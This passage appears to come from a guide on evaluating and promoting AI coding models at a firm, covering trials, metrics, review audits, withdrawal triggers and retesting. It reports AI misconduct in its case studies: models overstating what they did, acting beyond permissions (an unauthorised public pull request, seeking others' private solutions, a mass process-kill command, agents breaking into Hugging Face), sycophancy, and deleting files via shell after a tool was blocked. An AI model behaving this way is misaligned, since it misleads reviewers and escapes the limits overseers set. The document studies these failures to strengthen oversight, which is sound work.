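Zup offers a closer example of supervision during the small-group stage. Its developers moved gradually from approval mode, in which they confirm each action, to autonomous mode, in which the agent works with few interruptions. Even in approval mode, the agent reads files freely, because confirming each read would be too tedious. Pinto and colleagues also added a planning mode because developers wanted to check the agent's strategy for complex tasks before it changed anything. Developers chose when to switch to autonomous mode, but Pinto and colleagues do not report how long developers took to switch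 or whether errors rose afterwards.

Engineers' confidence in a coding tool is based on the particular model they have used. If the firm changes the model behind the tool, engineers who already work in autonomous mode may give the candidate the same freedom as the incumbent before it has proved reliable. The firm should therefore put everyone back in approval mode when they first receive the candidate. When it later compares the two models, engineers should use the same mode for both.

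The larger group provides enough work to compare the models on ordinary quality. It also includes engineers who would not have volunteered and repositories the small group did not work in. It still cannot show that serious failures are rare enough for a model to work without review.

In general use, the candidate gets the remaining work and, over time, harder requests. Once it handles every ticket, nobody can tell whether it caused a bad month, because there is no other model to compare it with. The firm could keep a comparison by leaving a random 5% of tickets with the incumbent for a few months. This would also keep the incumbent working in case the firm needs to return to it.

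### Assigning work fairly

Engineers choose different models for different jobs, so the firm should assign tickets to models at random. METR's trials of AI coding tools show both why random assignment is useful and how it can go wrong. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). But their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) reports in a later update. Those tools are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason not to base a promotion on how productive engineers feel.

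METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain and is redesigning the study.

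Engineers who dislike one of two agents may do something similar. Suppose the models are equally good and each receives 80 ordinary tickets and 20 hard ones. Engineers merge 70% of the ordinary changes without edits and 20% of the hard ones, so each model scores 60%. If they move ten of the candidate's hard tickets to the incumbent, the candidate's score rises to 64% and the incumbent's falls to 56%.

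To prevent this, the firm's software should record each ticket before randomly assigning it a model. The analysis should count the ticket under its assigned model, even if an engineer switches to another. Frequent switching makes any real difference between the models look smaller, so the firm should also report how often engineers switch.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found a similar distortion in public GitHub records. In one set of pull requests, developers merged work from Claude Opus 4.8 more often than work from Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points, although Fable 5 scored higher on benchmarks. When Hua compared only work by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

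Assigning tickets to the two models at random lets each engineer work with both, so differences between engineers largely cancel out. Related tickets should go to the same model, because otherwise one model may have to build on the other's bad code. The drawback of random assignment is that engineers have to keep switching between two agents that behave differently.

Assigning each engineer to one model avoids the switching but provides much less information. Changes by one engineer resemble one another, so the correction for tasks that share a repository applies too. Suppose each model has 25 engineers who make 30 changes each, and the correlation within an engineer's work is 0.05. Those 750 changes provide as much information as about 306 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of changes from the same 25 engineers would provide no more information than 500 independent ones. A reasonable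 compromise is for every engineer to alternate between the two models each week, with the first model chosen at random.

Both models must run over the same period. In April 2026 a fault in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and the newly released Opus 4.7. Hua suggests the fault as one possible reason merge rates fell after developers switched to Opus 4.7. A firm that compared the weeks before and after the switch could blame the new model for a fault in the harness.

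Novelty can distort the result in either direction. Engineers may try a new model on more work because they are curious, or get poor results because they still phrase their requests for the old one. The firm can leave the first two weeks out of its main comparison if it decides to do so in advance. It can also check whether the difference between the models keeps changing after those two weeks.

The firm must also review both models' code in the same way. Claude Code adds the model's name to its commits by default, so the firm should keep that name in its logs but hide it from reviewers. It should choose reviewers by the same rule for both models. Otherwise the new model's code may get closer scrutiny, and the firm will mistake the extra corrections for a higher error rate.

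### What to measure

The firm needs to define its live measures before the probation starts. Each of them can mislead.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged without edits | Share of all the agent's pull requests, including abandoned ones, that engineers merge exactly as proposed | Rises when reviewers stop reading carefully |
| Reverted within 30 days | Share of merged changes that a later change undoes within 30 days | Misses bad changes that engineers repair without undoing |
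| Review time | Minutes engineers spend reading and correcting each proposal | Hard to record accurately |
| Incidents | Failures in live use traced to a change, per 1,000 merged changes | Too few to compare, and often slow to trace |
| Out-of-scope actions | Attempts to use files, commands or systems outside the permissions given, including blocked attempts, per 1,000 runs | Misses anything the logs do not record |

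Hua's results show why a plain merge rate is not enough. A US export-control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the estimated change was −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

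These developers may have given their agents only work that the older model could already do, as Hua suggests. The merge rate also had little room to improve. In the week before they upgraded, developers merged 94.5% of their pull requests, and 84% of the developers merged every one. In a separate sample, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge usually meant only that the author was satisfied. A firm that required a higher merge rate might refuse every new model, however good.

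Elapsed review time is a poor measure of the minutes spent reviewing, because it includes the time a pull request waits in a queue. Automated reviewers make it even less reliable, because when a bot comments within seconds, a pull request can appear to have received prompt attention even though no person has looked at it.

The logs should record what each out-of-scope action did as well as which tool the agent used. At Zup, Pinto and colleagues found that blocking a file-deletion tool achieved little when the agent could still delete files with a shell command.

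### When approval means less

Suppose the candidate makes 80 sound proposals and 20 defective ones. Reviewers approve every sound one and catch 18 of the defective ones, so the approval rate is 82%. Two months later, the same reviewers are tired or have come to trust the agent, and they catch only 10 of the 20. The approval rate has risen to 90% and the share of approved changes with a defect has risen from 2.4% to 11%, although the model has not changed.

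Something like this may be happening in open-source projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over that period. The median size of the agents' pull requests did not change, so easier work doesn't obviously explain the rise. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds drift in how reviewers write their comments, but it appears to use the same reviews, so it is not independent support.

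A blind audit can distinguish better work by the model from weaker review. The firm draws approved changes at random from the early and late weeks of the probation and mixes them. Engineers who were not involved then review them from scratch, without knowing the model, the date or the original reviewer. If they find the same share of changes with defects in both periods, the original reviewers have probably not become careless. If the share is higher in the later weeks, more defects are getting past the original reviewers, regardless of the approval rate.

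To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.4% to 11%, the firm would need to audit about 130 changes from each period. At 12 minutes per change, the audits would take 52 hours, or longer if the auditors miss some defects.

Planting known defects among the live proposals takes less work. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 in the first fortnight and 18 of 30 in the last, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The harness must block the planted changes from being merged, and the firm should tell engineers beforehand that it runs such tests. It shouldn't plant so many defects that reviewers start hunting for them.

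Neither method tests whether the people responsible for a change understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check for AI laboratories in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. A probation could use a small version of this check by asking a few reviewers each week to explain something they approved. A reviewer who understands a change can still miss a bug in it, so this would supplement the defect audits.

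### Twice the pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how code review changed at one software company as AI took over most of its coding. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

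The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because the review process changed as well:

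| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

With fewer people looking closely, a stable merge rate could hide more defects. The revert figure can also be slow to show an increase in bad changes when output grows quickly. It divides this month's reverts by this month's pull requests, but many of those reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests. The number of reverts per developer did rise, by an estimated 1.4 times. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain.

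Data from other companies is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual productivity. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software for measuring engineering teams, but its figures include incidents, which He and colleagues could not count.

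The company's records also could not show which model was better. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three major model releases, then repeated the analysis for a month with no release. They found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases, because AI use was rising throughout the period. Even 28 months of detailed records are no substitute for assigning the models at random.

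### How long probation takes

During the larger-group stage, the two models work on different tickets, so the firm needs the sample-size formula for separate groups. With 95% confidence and 80% power, the number of changes per model is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the incumbent's rate and p₂ is the rate the firm wants to be able to detect. Detecting a rise in reverts from 3% to 6% takes about 750 changes for each model. The table assumes 100 changes a week for each model.

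| What the firm wants to establish (invented rates) | Changes per model | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether changes merged without edits fall from 60% to 50% | 385 | 4 |
| Whether reverts rise from 3% to 6% | 750 | 7 to 8 |
| Whether reverts rise from 3% to 4% | 5,300 | 53 |
| That serious defects occur in fewer than 1 in 2,500 changes, after none has appeared | 7,500 | 75 |

The revert comparison takes about 12 weeks in total because the last changes need another 30 days of follow-up. The last row uses the rule of three and assumes 100 relevant changes a week, more than three times the firm's actual number of documentation corrections.

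Limiting the candidate's share of the work makes the comparison slower. If the candidate received only 10% of the work, or 20 changes a week, detecting the same doubling in reverts would require about 520 of its changes, which would take 26 weeks. The plan therefore moves to an even split once the small group has finished. An e-process could end the stage sooner if one model is clearly better, but the firm should not count on that.

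Large platforms can measure much smaller differences. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a randomised test of design agents, covering 3.39 million tasks in nearly two months. In 87,416 conversations, users asked for corrections at rates of 37.91% and 38.05% in the two groups. The confidence interval for the relative change ran only from −2.0% to +2.7%. A firm with 200 changes a week can't get close to that precision before the next model arrives.

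Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. The average gap was about seven and a half weeks. Hua counts eight upgrades in the Opus and Sonnet families between February and September. A firm that started an eight-week comparison on release day would usually have a newer model to consider before it finished. At the Opus pace, about ten new Opus models would appear in 75 weeks.

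Five firms with 100 relevant changes a week each could observe 7,500 in 15 weeks by pooling their evidence. They would need the same model version, similar harnesses and permissions, and one definition of a serious defect. A provider could organise this across its customers, though it would have an interest in the result. Records from earlier model versions already exist, but there is no agreed way to decide how much a predecessor's clean record should count. Evidence about a fixed part of the harness, such as a program that rejects changes outside the documentation folder, carries over more safely to a new model version.

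The firm could also let the model merge only spelling corrections in internal guides without review, and have a program block any change to commands or links. If a serious defect there would cost $2,000 instead of $50,000, the break-even rate is 1 in 100, and about 300 clean changes are enough. That takes three weeks at 100 a week. This narrower permission saves less review time, but the firm can collect the evidence for it before the model is out of date. The firm shouldn't treat those 300 corrections as evidence for anything broader.

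**Skipping models.** If the firm considers only every second Opus release, it has about 15 weeks between candidates. That is enough for the 12-week revert comparison but not for the whole plan, which takes about 16 weeks. Considering every third release would leave time to spare. Hua's results suggest that the firm may lose little by waiting when the work is routine, although merge rates wouldn't measure better code or time saved. The firm loses more by waiting when a new model fixes a security problem or can do work that the incumbent can't.

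A provider can also force a change by retiring the incumbent model. GitLab aims to finish such replacements at least two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff date. A firm that skips releases should set the same deadline and work back from it to decide when its next probation must begin.

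## Granting, refusing and withdrawing promotion

After about 16 weeks of probation, the example firm has test scores, live results and engineers' opinions. The candidate has done as well as the incumbent on ordinary tickets. It has also written several hundred documentation corrections without a serious defect, but the firm's limit requires thousands. The firm now has to decide on both requests.

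### Checks that bear on the decision

Cheng (2026), in *From Experiments to Decisions*, proposes a rule for deciding on mixed evidence. Cheng studied the records of coding agents in a programming competition, where agents sometimes drew conclusions that earlier experiments did not support. Under the rule, the team lists in advance the checks that a decision requires, then asks two questions about each:

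- Did the candidate pass? The answer is pass, fail or unknown, and missing or conflicting results count as unknown.
- Is there good reason to think that the check bears on this decision? The answer is again yes, no or unknown.

The candidate is eligible for promotion only if the answer to both questions is yes for every required check. A pass on one check does not make up for a failure on another. An unknown answer also blocks promotion, but the team can keep testing.

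A check that measures the wrong thing can do harm. Cheng gives an example from geology, in which a model predicted rock formations along 155 wells. The team could adjust the model to each well using an early stretch where the formations were already known. They tried accepting an adjustment only if it reduced the error on that stretch by a set amount, then measured the error on the rest of the well.

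| Rule for accepting an adjustment | Wells adjusted | Error on the rest of the well (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust no wells | 0 | 6.5193 |
| Adjust every well | 155 | 6.5411 |
| Error must not rise | 96 | 6.5556 |
| Error must fall by 2% | 63 | 6.5538 |
| Error must fall by 5% | 25 | 6.5718 |

All three gates did worse than adjusting every well. The strictest gate did worst, even though it changed only 25 wells. Gains on the early stretch matched the direction of gains on the rest of the well only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The differences are small and come from one trained model, so Cheng treats them as evidence against this particular gate, not against gates in general. The results still show that a stricter threshold does not help when the check is unrelated to the outcome.

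Cheng has not tested whether the rule leads to better decisions, and people still have to judge what is relevant. The rule's main benefit is that the team has to write down why it relies on each check.

### The firm's decision record

The firm records both decisions on one page, so that a colleague can see what it relied on. All the figures are invented.

| | Replace the incumbent, with review | Merge documentation corrections without review |
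|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Granted | Refused, because the evidence is insufficient |
| **Applies to** | Candidate 2.1 in harness release 48, for bug fixes, tests and small features | The same version, for corrections to existing documentation |
| **Test result** | Candidate 148 of 200, incumbent 140. Difference between −3 and +11 points; limit −5 | No serious defect in 200 corrections |
| **Live result** | Merged without edits: 610 of 1,000 proposals, against 600. Reverted: 26 of 800 merged changes, against 24 | No serious defect in 115 corrections that the candidate marked as ready to merge |
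| **Serious failures** | None | None. With 315 clean corrections, the rate could still be 1 in 105; limit 1 in 2,500 |
| **Does not bear on the decision** | The laboratory's benchmark scores | The 148 passes; engineers' approval of 97% of corrections without changes |
| **Doubts raised** | Two engineers thought the candidate overstated its testing. A check of 60 summaries from each model found two overstatements by each | Graders missed 10 of 30 planted mistakes |
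| **Conditions** | Engineers review every change, and the incumbent stays available for three months | Engineers keep reviewing every correction |
| **Reopen if** | A withdrawal trigger occurs, or the model, harness, prompts or permissions change | The team makes a narrower request, or obtains much more evidence |

For the first request, the firm counted a task as passed only if the patch passed the tests and an engineer who did not know where it came from would merge it. A result based on tests alone would not have met Cheng's second condition, because lenient tests can hide a real loss.

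The live results are separate evidence for the same decision. For proposals merged without edits, the 95% interval for the difference between the candidate and the incumbent runs from about −3 to +5 points. For reverts it runs from −1.5 to +2.0 points, so the candidate is unlikely to have doubled the incumbent's 3% rate. The firm approved the replacement because it asked only whether the candidate was about as good as the incumbent.

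For the second request, nothing went wrong, but the result is still unknown. If graders also miss a third of serious mistakes in real corrections, the rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1 in 70. The firm can compare what each wrong decision would cost. At 1,500 corrections a year, refusing a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would give up about $22,500 a year, while promoting one with a rate of 1 in 105 would lose about $680,000.

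The wording of a refusal matters because people shorten decisions when they repeat them. Cheng describes an audit that stopped a proposed method because it was not new, before anyone had measured whether it worked. The coordinating agent acknowledged this correctly, but about 51 minutes later its summary listed the method among those the agents had "measured and closed". In the same way, "we could not show that it is safe enough" can become "we found it unsafe". It can also become "we tested it and nothing went wrong", which the next manager might take as a reason to grant the request.

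### A more capable model refused

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But it was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

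OpenAI had expected to use the model in Codex, its coding agent, as well as in ChatGPT, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Both faults are especially serious in a coding agent because reviewers partly rely on the agent's account of its work, and a team's limits on risk depend on the agent staying within its permissions.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that staying within scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A team that added up its scores for persistence, honesty and scope might have promoted it, because the gain in persistence could hide the losses in honesty and scope. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow miss. A fixed limit is most useful in such cases because narrow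 misses are the easiest to excuse.

The refusal probably hurt OpenAI, which announced it one day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched new models in the past. The company was also under scrutiny for earlier incidents with its agents, so it had a reputational reason to be strict.

A developer can keep working on a model after refusing to promote it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Any revised version is a new candidate and needs new tests. Refusing public release also does not restrict internal use, and Mint notes that many of OpenAI's publicly known incidents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

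### A promotion reversed

An older case involving a chatbot shows that a model can pass its checks and still be unfit for use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, OpenAI ran stored tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The stored tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh this vague unease against good results, and it decided to launch the model.

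The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's model passed its user trial, but that was not evidence against flattery, because people can like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and such ratings were among the measures it used in user trials. Any flaw that earned good ratings in training would therefore tend to earn them in the trial too. A firm would make the same mistake if it adjusted its agent's prompts to win more approvals, then cited the approval rate as proof of quality.

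OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers, and committed to blocking launches over concerns like theirs even when the metrics are good. Taken literally, this could let anyone who prefers the old model veto the new one. A better procedure is to turn each doubt into a question that the team can answer before the decision. The example firm did this when two engineers suspected the candidate of overstating its testing. If OpenAI had asked its testers what felt off and graded a few hundred answers for flattery, it might have found the fault before launch.

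### Access paused and restored

In 2026, OpenAI handled a different failure by pausing a model's use and later restoring it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

The model then did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public pull request, and the model opened one. Earlier models had given up on that step when their restrictions blocked them. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve.

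OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to forget them in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a session. Each step can look harmless even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.
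- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and in the several weeks since, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

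The order of these steps is worth copying, although the evidence for this recovery is modest. A replay does not reproduce a session exactly, so the model may not attempt the same thing again. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions since access resumed, so outsiders cannot calculate how rare a serious failure must now be.

A team should also review the severity ratings. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The team should rate such an event by what the command would have done, because a similar command may take effect next time.

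A firm that repairs its agent this way should reserve some of the observed failures solely for the replay, just as it keeps its 200 test tasks separate from its tuning tasks.

### Limited use or assurance beforehand

OpenAI takes the episode as support for limited, monitored deployment. Test conditions never perfectly match real use, so no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do. Anthropic's 24-hour review similarly missed behaviour that appeared only once staff were using the model.

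Other researchers want developers to justify a system's safety before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, in which a developer explains step by step why a system is safe enough for a particular use, in a form that critics can challenge. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and focuses mainly on internal deployment.

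The best reason for demanding an argument first is that even limited use can harm outsiders. Mint reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI learned from this, but the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI has moved some way towards prior assurance. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) was on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. This approach assumes that small runs predict the behaviour of large ones, and that assumption may fail if dangerous abilities appear only at the larger scale.

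The two positions depend on each other. Limited deployment first requires an argument about the worst the model could do with its access and whether a monitor would stop it in time. A safety case relies on assumptions about how people will use the model and how it will behave in long sessions. Whoever writes it needs evidence from real use to check those assumptions, and should state which observations would invalidate the argument.

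The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a team must know before the first real use, which should depend on how bad the first failure could be. The example firm could start its probation with a short safety argument: the agent could not reach live systems, an engineer read every change before merging it, and the firm could undo a bad change using the repository's history. That argument does not cover unreviewed merging, because a reader might follow a dangerous instruction before anyone noticed it. Where the harm could be irreversible or fall on outsiders, learning by limited use is a poor plan, and the team has to make its safety argument before the first use.

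### When the service gets worse

A model can also decline after promotion although nobody has changed it. The provider runs it on servers, with software that routes each request and selects each token, and faults there can spoil the output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
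- On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It reversed the change on September 2.
- In late August, new code for selecting tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

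About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, a session of 50 requests would have a 33% chance of including at least one. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

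Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had missed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores barely moved. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

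Pinning the model version would not have protected a customer from these faults. The platform matters too, because the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and under 0.0004% on Google's. A firm that qualifies a model on one platform and then uses it on another is running a different system from the one it qualified.

The example firm can watch for such faults by running a small test through the live service each week. The test uses 30 tasks that the candidate passed in every repeated run, and costs about $58 at $1.94 per task. If the candidate normally passes 98% of attempts at these tasks, and the firm investigates whenever four or more fail, a healthy service would cause a false alarm in about 1 week in 350. If the pass rate fell to 80%, the firm would have an 88% chance of noticing in a given week. If it fell only to 90%, the chance would be 35%,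 so engineers' complaints would remain an important source of evidence.

### Triggers and the way back

The firm should require strong evidence to promote a model but not to withdraw it, because returning to the incumbent by mistake loses a little quality for a week or two, while a bad model left in place can go on doing damage. The firm should set the triggers for withdrawal before promotion, since the people who argued for the new model will later have a reason to explain away bad results. Khan and K S propose that a coding agent lose its level of autonomy automatically when a measure passes its threshold, for example when the agent hands back unchecked code more often after an upgrade.

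| What the firm observes (invented triggers) | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| A serious failure, or any successful action outside the permissions | Stops the candidate everywhere and returns to the incumbent |
| More than five blocked out-of-scope attempts per 1,000 runs in a week | Makes engineers approve each action again while it investigates |
| At least 38 reverts among 800 changes merged in four weeks | Returns half the tickets to the incumbent, at random, and audits both models |
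| At least four failures in the weekly test | Runs both models on the 30 tasks, and returns to the incumbent if only the candidate does badly |
| Reviewers miss more than a third of planted defects | Gives the agent fewer tickets until reviewing improves |

The revert trigger is set at 38 reverts in four weeks so that chance alone will rarely set it off. If the true revert rate stays at 3%, the firm would see 38 or more in about one four-week period in 220, which is a false alarm about once in 17 years. If the rate doubled, it would see at least 38 in 94% of four-week periods. But reverts can take 30 days to appear, so the firm also needs faster triggers. If several measures cross their limits at once for both models, the cause is more likely to be the harness or the service than the candidate.

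These triggers help only if the firm can return to the incumbent. It should practise the switch before promotion and about once a month afterwards. A rehearsal can reveal that an access key has expired, that the old model cannot read the new one's notes, or that nobody has decided what happens to half-finished tickets.

When the firm withdraws a promotion, it also has to restore the harness and prompts with which it qualified the incumbent. If it adapted its prompts to the candidate and then swaps only the model, it will be running the incumbent in a setup that nobody has tested. It should store the incumbent's harness and prompts along with its version number. When the provider plans to retire the incumbent, the firm needs another qualified model to fall back on, or an arrangement for engineers to do the work themselves.

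Switching models does not undo the changes the candidate has already merged. At 200 changes a week, a fault that goes unnoticed for three weeks could leave 600 to check, which would take 120 hours at 12 minutes each. If the firm has recorded the model, harness and tools used for each change, engineers can start with the changes the fault is most likely to have affected.

### What to test again after a change

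A change to any part of the system can make earlier evidence out of date. Repeating every test after every edit would be impractical, so the firm can repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All of them, followed by a new probation. The count of clean runs starts again from zero |
| New harness release | The paired comparison, with the same model in the old and new harness. If tools or the control loop changed, also the stress tests |
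| Edited prompt | The tuning tasks and all past failures. If the edit concerns permissions or safety rules, also the stress tests |
| Wider permissions | The stress tests and the evidence on serious failures, against a limit recalculated for the new possible harm |
| New provider platform or serving setup | The weekly test, then the paired comparison if results differ |
| New group of users or reviewers | The small-group stage of probation and the review audits |

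These are minimum requirements for an agent whose work people review. An agent that can merge without review needs a stricter rule, because even a small prompt edit could change how often it fails seriously. After any change to such an agent's model, prompts or tools, the firm should review its work again until the firm has gathered new evidence for promotion. Narrowing an agent's permissions usually needs less testing, although the firm should check how the agent behaves without the access it used to have.

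Every retest should include past failures. In Cheng's records, one agent rejected a program because it failed 10 of 2,000 new cases. Another agent later accepted a program of the same name, which then failed 5 of 2,000. The records don't show that the second agent had read the warning. It would not have needed to read it if the earlier failures had been part of a compulsory test.

The firm should also test a new version before rejecting it for an older version's failure. Another program in the same records failed 94 of 266 stored cases, and a later program with the same cost score passed all 266. The firm should therefore store each failure with the exact version that produced it, and rerun the case on any version it wants to promote.

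Small changes can also cause problems in combination. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. The example firm should test the finished release as well as each edit. Every three months, it could also compare the current system with the stored version it originally promoted, using new tasks. At $1.94 per task, running both on 200 tasks costs about $780, plus the engineers' time for grading. If the current system is more than 5 points worse, the firm can return to the stored version and add the edits again one at a time.
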